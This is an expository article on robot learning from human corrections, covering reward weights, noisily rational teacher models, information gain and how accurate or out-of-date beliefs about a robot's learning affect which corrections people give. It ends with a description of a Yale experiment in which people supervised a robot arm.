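# How the accuracy of teachers' mental models affects the quality of their corrections to robots

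## How robots learn from corrections

Learning from corrections is a branch of robot learning in which a person watches a robot work and steps in when something looks wrong, which gives the robot evidence of how it should do the task. The person may push a robot arm aside, steer it, or give a new demonstration aimed at the error. They do not need to program, but they do need to know what the task should look like. They decide what to correct based on what they believe the robot has already learned. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this belief the teacher's mental model of the robot. It may well be wrong, since the person cannot see the software in which the learning happens, and a teacher with a wrong belief may repeat a lesson the robot has already had and skip one it needs.

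The harm from such a mistake depends on what the robot does with a correction. Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop, for a person who wants the cup upright and well clear of the laptop. Someone demonstrates the task while concentrating on the cup's angle and on not hitting anything, and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot later keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

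### Rewards, features and weights

A robot needs some way to represent what the person wants. The usual choice is a reward function, a score that the robot gives to possible behaviours. The score is a sum over features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the distance to the laptop or the tilt of the cup, and each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts:

reward of a path = (laptop weight × laptop distance) + (tilt weight × cup tilt)

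With a positive laptop weight, paths farther from the laptop score higher, and with a negative tilt weight, paths with more tilting score lower. The designers supply the features, which the robot can measure on any path it considers, but it has to infer the weights from the person. Given a set of weights, it plans the path with the highest score.

A weighted sum represents preferences crudely. It cannot express, for instance, that tilt matters far more when the cup is above the laptop, unless a designer adds a feature for that combination. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, compared weighted sums with small neural networks on 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm, using each to infer where the person wanted the arm to go. With their most accurate method of interpreting the corrections, the error was 1.57 for the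 weighted sum and 0.07 for the network, where zero is a perfect match. They used recorded corrections and have not yet used the learned scores to control a moving robot. For teaching, one advantage of a weighted sum over a network is that each weight stands for something a person can name.

### The noisily rational teacher

People correct imprecisely, so a robot should not take every push as exact. The standard model is the noisily rational teacher, a person who picks better actions more often than worse ones, with some error. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward:

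P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Here β represents how reliable the person is. When β is 1, a person choosing between two paths picks the better one about 73 percent of the time if the paths' rewards differ by 1, and about 95 percent of the time if they differ by 3.

The robot uses this model to infer the weights from the person's corrections. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, and after each correction it raises the probability of the weights that would have made the correction likely. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the laptop matters and that it doesn't. If a push away from the laptop is four times as likely from a person who cares about the laptop as from one who doesn't, the probability that the laptop matters rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This distribution is the robot's estimate. It contains a best guess at the weights, and its spread measures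 how unsure the robot still is.

Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β, so that a person can be careful about tilt and careless about the laptop in the same movement. In their formula, a feature affects the demonstrations only through the product of its β and its weight. When that product is close to zero, as in the demonstrations where the distance to the laptop varies, the robot cannot determine whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was attending to something else. A feature is underspecified when it matters to the person but the teaching leaves its weight unclear in this way.

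### From a push to new weights

The older response to a push was to give way and then return. Under impedance control, still the most common scheme when this research began, the arm behaves like a damped spring around its planned path, and a person who wants a different path has to keep pushing. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the push is evidence: if the person had to intervene, then the planned path was wrong, and so were the weights that produced it. Their robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result to be roughly the path the person wanted. It then compares the two paths, feature by feature:

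new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The robot replans its movement with the new weights while the task is still under way. The rule for updating the weights follows from the noisily rational model after several approximations, which make it fast enough to use while the arm is moving.

Suppose the arm starts with a weight of 0.5 on laptop distance and −1.0 on cup tilt. It plans a path close to the laptop, and the person pushes the arm away, tipping the cup a little. The step size is 1.

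| | Laptop distance | Cup tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Corrected path | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change in feature | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| New weight | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Under the old weights, the planned path scores 0.00 and the corrected path −0.05, so the robot prefers its own plan. Under the new weights, the scores are 0.08 and 0.16, so it prefers the corrected path. The push taught the robot to avoid the laptop by raising the laptop weight, as the person intended. But it also changed the tilt weight from −1.0 to −0.8, which unintentionally weakened the penalty for tilting the coffee.

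As one of their approximations, Bajcsy and colleagues kept only the most probable set of weights, rather than the whole distribution. This limits what the robot can tell its teacher, because it has no record of how uncertain its best guess is. Losey and O'Malley (2018) objected in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* that a robot should also track its uncertainty.

The 2017 rule nevertheless worked well in its first trial. Ten people corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes, they used less force and spent less time pushing than they did with impedance control, and the arm stayed closer to the path the experimenters had asked for. Each task had only one weight to learn, so a push could not disturb any others. Participants thought the learning robot understood them better, but they did not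 find it more predictable. They rated the ease of anticipating its response to a correction at 4.7 out of 7, against 4.9 for the robot that did not learn. One said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

Later work still compares two paths but relaxes the assumptions behind the comparison. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets a series of pushes together, whereas the 2017 rule treats each push as separate evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, not that it is the person's ideal, which suits someone who is just trying to save the laptop. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that the timing of a correction helped a robot infer the goal from the correction's first instant, though it added little to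 a precise estimate once the person had finished.

### Unintended learning

The weakened tilt rule in the table is a case of unintended learning, a change to a weight that the person meant to leave alone. This is hard to avoid by pushing more carefully, because an arm with seven joints rarely changes only one aspect of its motion, and someone hurrying to save a laptop is not watching the angle of the cup. Bajcsy and her co-authors took up the problem in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, whose abstract appeared in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). The paper starts from the premise that real users do not isolate exactly what was wrong.

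The paper's remedy is for the robot to assume that each push is about one feature, pick the feature that changed most, and update only that weight. In the worked example, laptop distance changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.2, so the laptop weight becomes 0.8 and the tilt weight stays at −1.0. The robot can still pick the wrong feature. If the push had moved the arm only 0.1 further from the laptop while tipping the cup by 0.2, the robot would have weakened the rule against tilting and learned nothing about the laptop.

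*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) combines the two earlier papers and reports the tests. In simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. When the robot updated the weights of all features at once, this person had to correct it during 5.24 timesteps on average, partly to undo what it had learned from earlier pushes. When it updated only one feature's weight at a time, the average fell to 3.56 timesteps. The two update rules performed identically when the simulated person never pulled the cup by accident.

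The results with twelve real people were more mixed. When both the height of the cup and its angle were wrong at the outset, updating one feature at a time gave better final weights. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the cup's angle but learned the height less well than the older rule did. This may be because the robot learns nothing about height from a push that happens to turn the cup more than it lowers it. In both tasks, the one-feature rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction but made no significant difference to how much time or force people used. Unlike people using a robot at home, the participants had been told how each version would use their pushes, so they all began with a correct idea of the learning rule.

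Physical corrections can still be ambiguous. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) note that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. They put a harmless cup beside the laptop and recorded the arm moving away from both. None of the learning methods they tried identified the laptop as the thing to avoid. When they instead kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one method learned a preference close to the true one. The researchers produced all these examples themselves, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

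### What the teacher thinks the robot has learned

All of these methods try to close the gap between what the person wants and what the robot has learned. But the corrections the robot receives also depend on what the person thinks it has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, represent these three things separately. What the person wants is a set of true weights, and what the robot has learned is a probability distribution over those weights. What the person thinks the robot has learned is a probability distribution over the state of the robot's learning, which the person must build up from what the robot does (in that paper, from the questions it asks).

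Because people presumably don't think in numerical weights, Habibian and colleagues describe the robot's learning by the behaviour it would lead to: the feature values to expect if the robot acted now, and how much they would vary across the weights it hasn't ruled out. For the coffee cup, the expected tilt might be 0.1 with no variation, and the expected distance from the laptop 0.5, give or take 0.3. The robot has then learned the tilt but is still uncertain about the distance. A teacher with an accurate mental model would give much the same description in words.

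The 2017 model of the teacher does not include such a belief. In its equation, the person chooses each push as though the robot will act optimally from the next moment on, which amounts to assuming that one push is enough to teach it everything. In practice, people look for signs of what the arm will do next. Losey and colleagues deliberately kept some resistance in their robot arm because someone who feels none cannot easily infer the arm's current path and so does not know whether to correct it again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that the field has assumed, among other things, that people can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary.

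*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes the person's belief about what the robot will do. In its model, a person tends to intervene when their own action seems better than the one they expect from the robot by more than the effort of intervening. If the person's action is worth 1.0 and the effort is 0.3, someone who expects the arm to head straight for the laptop, an outcome worth 0.2, has about a 69 percent chance of intervening. Someone who expects it to swerve in time, an outcome worth 0.9, has about a 42 percent chance. Both are watching the same arm with the same weights. In the simulated tests, the stand-in for the person's mental model came from recordings of the robot's own behaviour, so it was more accurate than a newcomer's guess is likely to be.

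The quality of a correction depends on what the robot has already learned as well as on how skillfully the person pushes. An informative correction reduces the robot's uncertainty about the weights; researchers measure the expected reduction in bits and call it information gain. A well-targeted correction addresses something the robot still has wrong. A correction is often both, but a push can resolve the robot's uncertainty about the arm's speed, which the person hardly cares about, and leave the laptop in danger. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, argues that teaching goes faster when people know what the robot does and does not understand, because they can concentrate on what it is unsure of. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the same effect.

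A redundant correction gives the robot little or no new information. It wastes the person's time, and under the update rule it can also make the robot's weights less accurate. Suppose the robot has already learned to keep away from the laptop. Its weights are 0.8 for laptop distance and −1.0 for tilt, and it plans a path with a laptop distance of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.1. The person has not noticed the change and guides the arm past the laptop at the same distance, but tips the cup to 0.3. The laptop weight stays the same because the distance has not changed, while the 0.2 increase in tilt moves the tilt weight to −0.8. Updating one feature at a time does not prevent this error, since tilt is the only feature that changed. A person who knew that the arm was already keeping its distance would have left it alone.

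## How a teacher's belief decides which correction is given

Someone watching the arm carry the coffee can usually respond in more than one way. They might pull the arm away from the laptop, level the cup or let the arm continue, depending on what they think the robot still has to learn.

In the standard model from machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples for a learner, the teacher keeps a running guess of the robot's estimate and revises that guess after every correction. The teacher also predicts how each possible next correction would change the robot's estimate, and gives the one that should improve it most. The noisily rational teacher, by contrast, only tries to act well and doesn't consider what the robot will learn from the correction.

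An action that does a task well may still teach it poorly. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, illustrates this with even numbers. A random draw of even numbers is as likely to produce {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but a learner who sees three 2s will probably conclude that the lesson is about the number 2. A good example has to rule out other conclusions the learner might draw, so the teacher needs some idea of what those are.

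### What a correction is worth in bits

To calculate information gain, researchers usually measure the robot's uncertainty by its entropy. If the robot gives a rule the probability p of being right, its uncertainty about that rule is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5, as with a coin toss, and to 0 when the robot is certain either way.

Suppose the robot is 50 percent sure that it should avoid the laptop and 95 percent sure that the cup must stay upright. Its uncertainty is then 1 bit about the laptop and only 0.29 bits about the cup. Each correction concerns one of the two rules and reports the truth about it with 90 percent reliability, since people push imprecisely. Some of what the robot cannot predict about a correction is therefore just noise, which has to come off the total:

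information gain = H(probability that the correction supports the rule) − H(0.9)

For the laptop, the robot expects a supporting correction with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For the cup, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the gain is 0.584 − 0.469 = 0.115 bits. The laptop correction gives the robot more than four times as much information, although the person pushes equally well in both cases.

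Now let c be the probability that the teacher picks the laptop, the feature that is still open:

expected gain = 0.53c + 0.12(1 − c)

A teacher who always picks the laptop gives the robot 0.53 bits of information per correction. One who chooses between the laptop and the cup by tossing a coin gives about 0.32, and one who is convinced that the cup is the problem gives 0.12. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni score human teachers similarly in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), dividing each example's information gain by that of the best one available. On that scale, the correction about the cup scores 0.22.

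The best choice of correction changes as the robot learns. If the first correction supports keeping away from the laptop, the robot becomes 90 percent sure of that rule, and a second correction about the laptop would give it 0.21 bits of information on average. If the second also supports the rule, a third would give only 0.03 bits, less than the 0.12 bits from a correction about the cup, so the teacher should then choose the cup. If corrections were perfectly reliable, even the second correction about the laptop would give no information.

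A gain in bits does not guarantee a better robot, however. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, separate the two for a robot that discards the weights each lesson rules out. They measure the robot's progress by alignment, the average match between the weights it still considers possible and the true ones:

increase in alignment = (2^bits − 1) × aim

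The aim of a lesson is how much worse than average the discarded weights were. A lesson that discards half of the possibilities delivers 1 bit and improves the robot by 1 times the aim, while one that discards three quarters delivers 2 bits and improves it by 3 times the aim. If the discarded weights were better than average, the aim is negative, and the robot becomes more certain but worse.

The robot can also fail to use some of the information in a correction. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of software that people correct as it divides images into regions, distinguishes the information in a correction from the effect of the learner's update, because a learner that updates only approximately may not use everything it receives. The one-feature-at-a-time rule is an approximate update that, by design, ignores most of what a push changed.

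### From belief to choice

The teacher's mental model enters the calculation through c. *Showing versus Doing* gives a formula for a teacher who chooses examples by their effect on the learner, and it carries over to corrections:

P(correction) ∝ (probability that the robot would then have the right rules)^α

The exponent α plays the same role as β does for the noisily rational teacher. When α is 0, the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows, the teacher picks the best correction more reliably. The probability in brackets describes the robot, but the teacher can only get it from their mental model.

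In the coffee example, after a supporting correction about the laptop, the robot would have both rules right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. After a supporting correction about the cup, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.994 = 0.497. A teacher who knows this picks the laptop 63 percent of the time when α is 1 and 94 percent of the time when α is 5. Under the same formula, a teacher who has the robot's knowledge backwards, and thinks it is 95 percent sure about the laptop and 50 percent sure about the cup, would pick the cup at those same rates.

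| Teacher | Picks the laptop (c) | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, α = 5 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Accurate belief, α = 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Reversed belief, α = 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Reversed belief, α = 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Choosing corrections carefully strengthens the effect of the teacher's belief. It raises the expected gain from 0.38 to 0.51 bits when the belief is accurate and lowers it from 0.27 to 0.14 bits when the belief is reversed. A careful teacher with the reversed belief does worse than someone who picks at random, so urging that teacher to think harder about each correction would make the teaching worse. The exact figures depend on the 50, 95 and 90 percent assumed at the start, but careful choice lowers the expected gain whenever one feature is more open than the other and the teacher has them the wrong way round.

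### Simulated teachers with partly wrong beliefs

A real teacher is more likely to be wrong about one particular thing than to have everything backwards. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) simulated three such errors and tested whether a signal from the robot would correct them. The robot had to learn to sort 50 objects into three bins, using a weighted sum of three features that describe how well an object matches a bin, such as distance, colour or shape. The teacher picked an object and showed which bin it belonged in. The robot's score was the average probability it gave to the correct bin across all the objects.

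In half of the conditions, the robot also disclosed its estimate to the teacher. When the teacher picked up an object, the robot indicated the bin where it expected the object to go and moved faster the more confident it was.

Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher:

- The iterative teacher keeps a single running guess at the robot's estimate. It begins by assuming that the robot considers all weights equally likely, and gives the example that should raise the robot's score most.
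- The uncertainty-aware teacher keeps several candidate descriptions of the robot, each with a probability, and gives the example that works best on average across them. At the outset it treats the ordinary robot, with no bias and all three features, as ten times likelier than any other candidate.
- The random teacher picks examples without regard to what the robot knows.

The iterative and uncertainty-aware teachers both know how the robot updates its weights after an example. They plan only one example ahead, whereas the teacher in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) plans a whole sequence of answers to a learner's questions.

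The iterative teacher adjusts its guess only when a disclosure contradicts it. Huang and colleagues added this restriction because disclosures would otherwise make a teacher with a perfect model teach worse, since each confirmation would shift a guess that was already right.

The errors concern where the robot starts and what it is able to represent.

| Mismatch | What the teacher may not know | Can the robot learn the task? |
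|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | The robot starts with a strong bias towards one randomly chosen set of weights | Yes |
| Missing feature | The robot ignores one of the three features | No |
| Wrong generalisation | The robot learns separate weights for each bin, nine in all, where three would serve for every bin | No |

Disclosure led teachers to choose better examples only when the robot's prior was wrong. In that case, the teacher could discover the robot's bias and pick objects that contradicted it. When the robot lacked a feature or generalised in the wrong way, no choice of objects could have taught it the task, so a more accurate belief could not improve the teacher's examples.

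Disclosure had a wider effect on what the teachers believed about the robot. Without it, they considerably overestimated how well the robot would sort, because they assumed it had learned what an ordinary learner would have learned from what they had shown. With disclosure, the iterative and uncertainty-aware teachers tracked the robot's score accurately under most of the mismatches, and the uncertainty-aware teacher's estimate was nearly perfect under all of them. An accurate estimate is useful even when the robot cannot learn the task, because a teacher who sees that the score has stopped rising can stop teaching. The uncertainty-aware teacher could also work out which feature was missing, and so which future tasks the robot would fail.

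Huang and colleagues point out that this success depends on a strong assumption, that the teacher's candidates always included the true description of the robot. A teacher who never considers that a robot might be unable to perceive laptops would not have that description among their candidates. Still, the researchers found much the same pattern when they replaced the simulated teachers with people.

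### Errors about knowledge and errors about speed

A teacher who overestimates a robot may think that it knew more at the start than it did, or that it learns more from each example than it does. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* that these errors have very different consequences. In their model, the learner scores every rule it is considering. Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies that rule's score by 1 − r, where r is the learning rate. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that will bring the learner's error below a target.

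If the teacher is wrong about the scores the learner starts with, the damage has a limit:

final error ≤ target × (1 + largest overestimate) / (1 − largest underestimate)

If every score in the teacher's model is within 20 percent of the true score, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the target (1.2 / 0.8). The teacher needs no more examples than a perfectly informed teacher would need to reach an error target one third lower.

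A mistake about the learning rate has no such limit. Devidze and colleagues proved that, for a mistake of any size, there are tasks on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time, and tasks on which the teacher uses as many examples as it would take to make the learner almost perfect. Suppose the true rate is 0.5, so that each example halves the score of a wrong rule. It then takes seven examples to reduce that score to 1 percent of its starting value or less. A teacher who thinks the rate is 0.9 will stop after two examples, when the score is still at 25 percent, while one who thinks it is 0.1 will give 44.

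Devidze and colleagues then simulated the teaching of a real classification problem, telling moths from butterflies in 160 images. The simulated teachers still taught well when they were wrong about the learner's starting knowledge. When they misjudged the learning rate, most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong time, and less from choosing the wrong images. The paper proposes deciding when to stop by measuring the learner's progress during teaching instead of calculating it in advance.

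A teacher's beliefs about what a robot knows can still matter, because the limit on the final error is tight for a 20 percent error in those beliefs but loosens quickly as that error grows. If the robot is undecided about the laptop and the teacher thinks it is 99 percent sure of the right rule, the teacher has underestimated the wrong rule's score by 98 percent and overestimated the right rule's score by 98 percent. Under the formula, the final error can then be up to 99 times the target. The strong bias that Huang and colleagues gave their robot was also much larger than a 20 percent error, which may be why it misled their teachers.

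Some kinds of teaching also require exact knowledge of the learner. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) studied a learner that estimates a quantity by combining its initial guess with the examples it receives. They proved that a teacher with perfect knowledge of this learner can bring it to the target in a finite number of examples, but that a teacher without that knowledge loses this guarantee. For example, a learner might start at 0, give that guess the weight of one example, and need to reach 10. A teacher who knows all this shows it a 20, and the average is exactly 10. A teacher who thinks the learner started at 4 shows it a 16, which leaves it at 8. A teacher who makes no assumptions can only show 10 repeatedly, which moves the learner to 5, then 6.7, then 7.5, without ever reaching 10.

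All of these learners draw the right conclusions from what they see. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops that assumption. The teacher has to estimate how often the learner reasons wrongly and choose a set of examples that will probably leave it approximately right, so the teacher can also be mistaken about the learner's error rate.

### Beliefs that go out of date

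A teacher's belief can be accurate when it forms but wrong by the time the teacher uses it. Mirenzi and Admoni call the resulting gap teacher-model drift. Their example is a household robot that several family members teach to set the table. On Monday, one person teaches it about utensils, and on Thursday, another corrects where it puts the mug. When the first person returns, they teach the mug's position again because they did not see Thursday's lesson.

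In their model, the teacher shows the robot two arrangements and marks the better one, and the robot discards every set of weights that disagrees. A robot that chooses its own questions cannot expect more than 1 bit from each, since it does not know which way the answer will go. A teacher does know, and can pick a comparison that discards three quarters of the possibilities at a stroke, for 2 bits. But the teacher works this out from their own picture of what the robot still considers possible. Mirenzi and Admoni proved that drift can eat into the result:

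bits delivered ≥ bits the teacher expects to deliver − drift

Here drift is the amount of teaching, in bits, that the robot has absorbed without the teacher knowing. Suppose the teacher thinks 16 sets of weights are still possible, but someone else's lesson has already cut the number to 4. The drift is then 2 bits. The teacher chooses a comparison that would cut 16 to 4, expecting it to deliver 2 bits. It delivers nothing if it leaves the same 4 sets the robot already has, and the full 2 bits if it leaves only one of them. The formula therefore gives the worst case, and it can greatly overestimate the loss when several other teachers have taught the robot different things.

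A redundant lesson still brings the teacher up to date. In the example, the teacher's picture shrinks from 16 possibilities to the same 4 that the robot has, and the drift disappears. The robot could have given the teacher this information without the lesson.

Simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni suggest that out-of-date beliefs increase the number of lessons a robot needs by more than a third on average. Four teachers took turns giving two lessons each until the robot's alignment reached 0.8. When every teacher's beliefs about the robot were up to date, the robot needed about 0.8 lessons for each weight it had to learn. It needed about 1.1 when the teachers did not see one another's lessons, and about 1.6 when it chose its own questions. For a task with 20 weights, that is roughly 16, 22 and 32 lessons, so even teachers with out-of-date beliefs taught the robot faster than it could learn by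 asking. These teachers were otherwise ideal, because they knew the true weights exactly and understood how the robot learns, so the 22 lessons are probably optimistic for a family.

### Finding out what the robot knows

A teacher who knows very little about the learner gains nothing from choosing examples cleverly unless the learner gives feedback. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues proved in *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019) that a teacher who does not know which rules the learner can consider can do no better than provide random examples if the two do not interact. If they do interact, the teacher can find a good set of examples efficiently. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) for a learner whose own preferences limit how it will behave. A teacher who cannot see these limits and gets no feedback can generally do no better than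 one who ignores them.

Several researchers have therefore built teachers that test the learner. Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, let the teacher question a learner whose state it cannot fully observe. In *Know Thy Student* (2022), Wang, Wu and Goodman have the teacher diagnose which parts of an environment the student has not explored, to avoid redundant demonstrations. The teacher in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) can only watch the learner attempt the task once per round, from a starting point the teacher picks.

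Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such testing helps. Their learner drove a simulated car and inferred a reward function from demonstrations. It already knew how to avoid other cars and stones, but still had to learn to keep off the grass, give pedestrians room and stay out of the carpool lane. One teacher knew the learner's weights and update rule. Under some technical conditions, the number of demonstrations this teacher needs grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number. A second teacher did not know the weights or the rule. After every five demonstrations, it watched the learner drive and chose the demonstration where the learner's driving fell furthest short of the teacher's. A third picked demonstrations at random.

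The teacher that only watched the learner drive did nearly as well as the fully informed teacher, and better on the carpool lane. It also taught much faster than the random teacher because it spent most of its demonstrations on skills the learner did not yet have. It updated its estimate of the learner's skills only after each test, so it chose demonstrations in blocks of five on the same kind of road. To teach a robot, then, a person might not need to know its weights or how it updates them, if they can see often enough what it does badly.

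### Lessons the robot cannot take in

However, a teacher that focuses on where the robot fails can spend too much time on something the robot cannot learn. Kamalaruban and colleagues changed their driving environment so that the carpool lane was a good place to drive unless police were present. The learner's reward function, a weighted sum of features, could not represent that exception. The teacher that watched for the worst driving kept returning to this situation, where the learner made no progress, and neglected everything else, so it did worse overall than the random teacher. The problem went away when the researchers gave the learner a reward function that could represent the exception.

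This teacher was right that the learner was wrong about the carpool lane. Its only mistake was assuming that another demonstration would help. A person makes the same mistake if they keep pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop when the robot has no feature that represents the laptop.

The 2026 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* models a signal as carrying no usable information for a learner that lacks the concept needed to interpret it. In its worked example, the best teacher spends the first round supplying the missing concept and only then gives information about the target. A teacher who overestimates the learner starts with the target and wastes the first round.

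If the teacher cannot supply the missing feature, the best demonstration may not show the best behaviour. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go to the right end and move back and forth between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 per step. But this learner cannot distinguish that from moving back and forth at the left end, which averages −0.75. The teacher can limit the possible loss by instead demonstrating movement back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner will then average either 0.25 or, if it picks the mirror image, −0.25.

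Haug and colleagues also measure how much is at stake, using a quantity they call the teaching risk. When the true weights are scaled to a length of 1, the teaching risk is the length of the part of them that the robot cannot perceive. If the true weights are 0.8 for laptop distance and −0.6 for tilt, a robot that cannot measure laptop distance has a teaching risk of 0.8, and one that cannot measure tilt has a risk of 0.6. A robot that matches the teacher perfectly on everything it can perceive may still lose reward in proportion to this number. In their model, the teacher knows exactly which features the robot lacks, but someone teaching a robot at home would first have to discover that a feature is missing.

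### When a false belief does no harm

Some false beliefs do not change which correction a teacher gives. A teacher might think the robot is 70 percent sure about the laptop and 80 percent sure about the cup, when the true figures are 50 and 95. The teacher is still right that the robot is less sure about the laptop, so a teacher who picks the best correction will still give one about the laptop. To choose once between two features, the teacher only needs to rank them correctly. The size of the error starts to matter later, when the teacher has to judge how many corrections about the laptop are enough.

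In other cases, a fixed teaching plan works whatever the learner currently believes. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, studied learners that discard every rule inconsistent with the examples so far and then adopt one of the remaining rules. If the learner's preference among those rules does not depend on the one it held before, a teacher who can see its current rule needs as many examples in the worst case as a teacher who can't. Both must eliminate every rule the learner might prefer to the correct one, whichever rule it currently holds.

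The result changes for learners that prefer rules close to their current one, as many learning programs do. In one of the paper's examples, such a learner searches a square grid for a target while the teacher rules out cells. A teacher who can see the learner's position needs fewer examples, and the saving grows at least in proportion to the grid's width. A robot that adjusts its weights slightly after each push also starts each update from its current weights. Because the updates are predictable, a teacher who knew the starting weights and the update rule could in principle calculate the current weights without observing them, but people who correct robots seldom know either.

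A teacher's belief about the robot makes no difference when the lesson leaves no choice of which feature to teach. When the robot has only one weight to learn, as in each task of the 2017 trial by Bajcsy and colleagues, every correction concerns the right feature. The teacher also has no feature to choose when one demonstration conveys them all. For example, if the person carries the cup past the laptop themselves and the robot can infer both rules from the movement with 90 percent reliability, the robot gains 0.53 + 0.12 = 0.65 bits.

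Few demonstrations are likely to be that complete, because people attend to some features more than others, as in the coffee example of Merker and colleagues. Suppose the movement conveys the feature the person is thinking about with 90 percent reliability and the other feature with 60 percent. A person who concentrates on the laptop then gives the robot 0.54 bits of information, while a person who thinks the robot has already learned about the laptop, and so concentrates on the cup, gives it 0.14 bits.

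## Missed and needless corrections to a robot that does not reveal its estimate

Before choosing what to correct, a person has to decide whether to correct anything. If the robot does not reveal its estimate, they have to use its behaviour and their existing beliefs about it to predict whether it is about to fail. If they wait until the coming failure is obvious from the path of the coffee-carrying arm, the cup may already be over the keyboard.

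Teachers who cannot see the robot's estimate can make two kinds of mistake. They miss a correction when they leave the robot alone and it goes on to fail, and they make a needless one when they interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. A needless correction can still teach the robot something if it was heading for the right place but its estimate was uncertain. A missed correction gives the robot nothing to learn from, and it does more harm if the robot treats the teacher's silence as approval.

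### Silence as approval

The 2017 update rule changes the weights only when someone pushes, but many later algorithms also learn from the periods when no one intervenes. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argued that a person who doesn't intervene is also giving feedback about the robot's situation, its action or both. Their system learned to avoid collisions in a driving task from about one minute of expert control. Korkmaz and Bıyık similarly reason that if the person chose not to take over, the robot must have been doing well enough. In their study with ten people and a real robot arm, participants intervened only about 30 to 40 percent of the time.

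This reading of silence is only as reliable as the person's prediction. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate mental model of the robot, which they list as a limitation of their method. They also showed each participant three of the robot's attempts before the experiment began, which made the assumption more likely to hold. *RLIF* (2023) tests its learning method partly on simulated experts, who intervene with a fixed probability whenever the robot's action is worse than their own by more than a set margin. The paper acknowledges that real people may not behave like this. For example, their margin could depend on how well the robot has done so far.

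### The Yale experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this at Yale University in 2025. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to pick up a coloured shape and put it in the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it at any point. Half the participants had a competent robot, whose planned path would succeed on 75 percent of attempts, and half had an incompetent one, whose path would succeed on 25 percent. In half the planned failures the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes.

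The researchers also varied how easy the motion was to read. Legible motion lets an observer quickly work out the robot's goal. The arm usually exaggerates its movement, for instance by swinging out to the left early on when it is going to the left of two holes. Predictable motion takes the short, efficient path that an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Illegible motion starts out towards holes that are not the robot's goal. The two levels of competence and three kinds of motion gave six combinations, each shown to a different group of ten people. Even legible motion reveals only where the arm is going, not how sure the robot is or what it has learned from earlier corrections.

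The experimenters told participants that the robot learned from them in real time and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but its paths were fixed in advance and everyone received the full bonus. Someone who corrected the same kind of mistake all session would have seen no improvement. The experiment therefore tests beliefs about how capable a robot is, and cannot show whether better-judged corrections would have taught it more.

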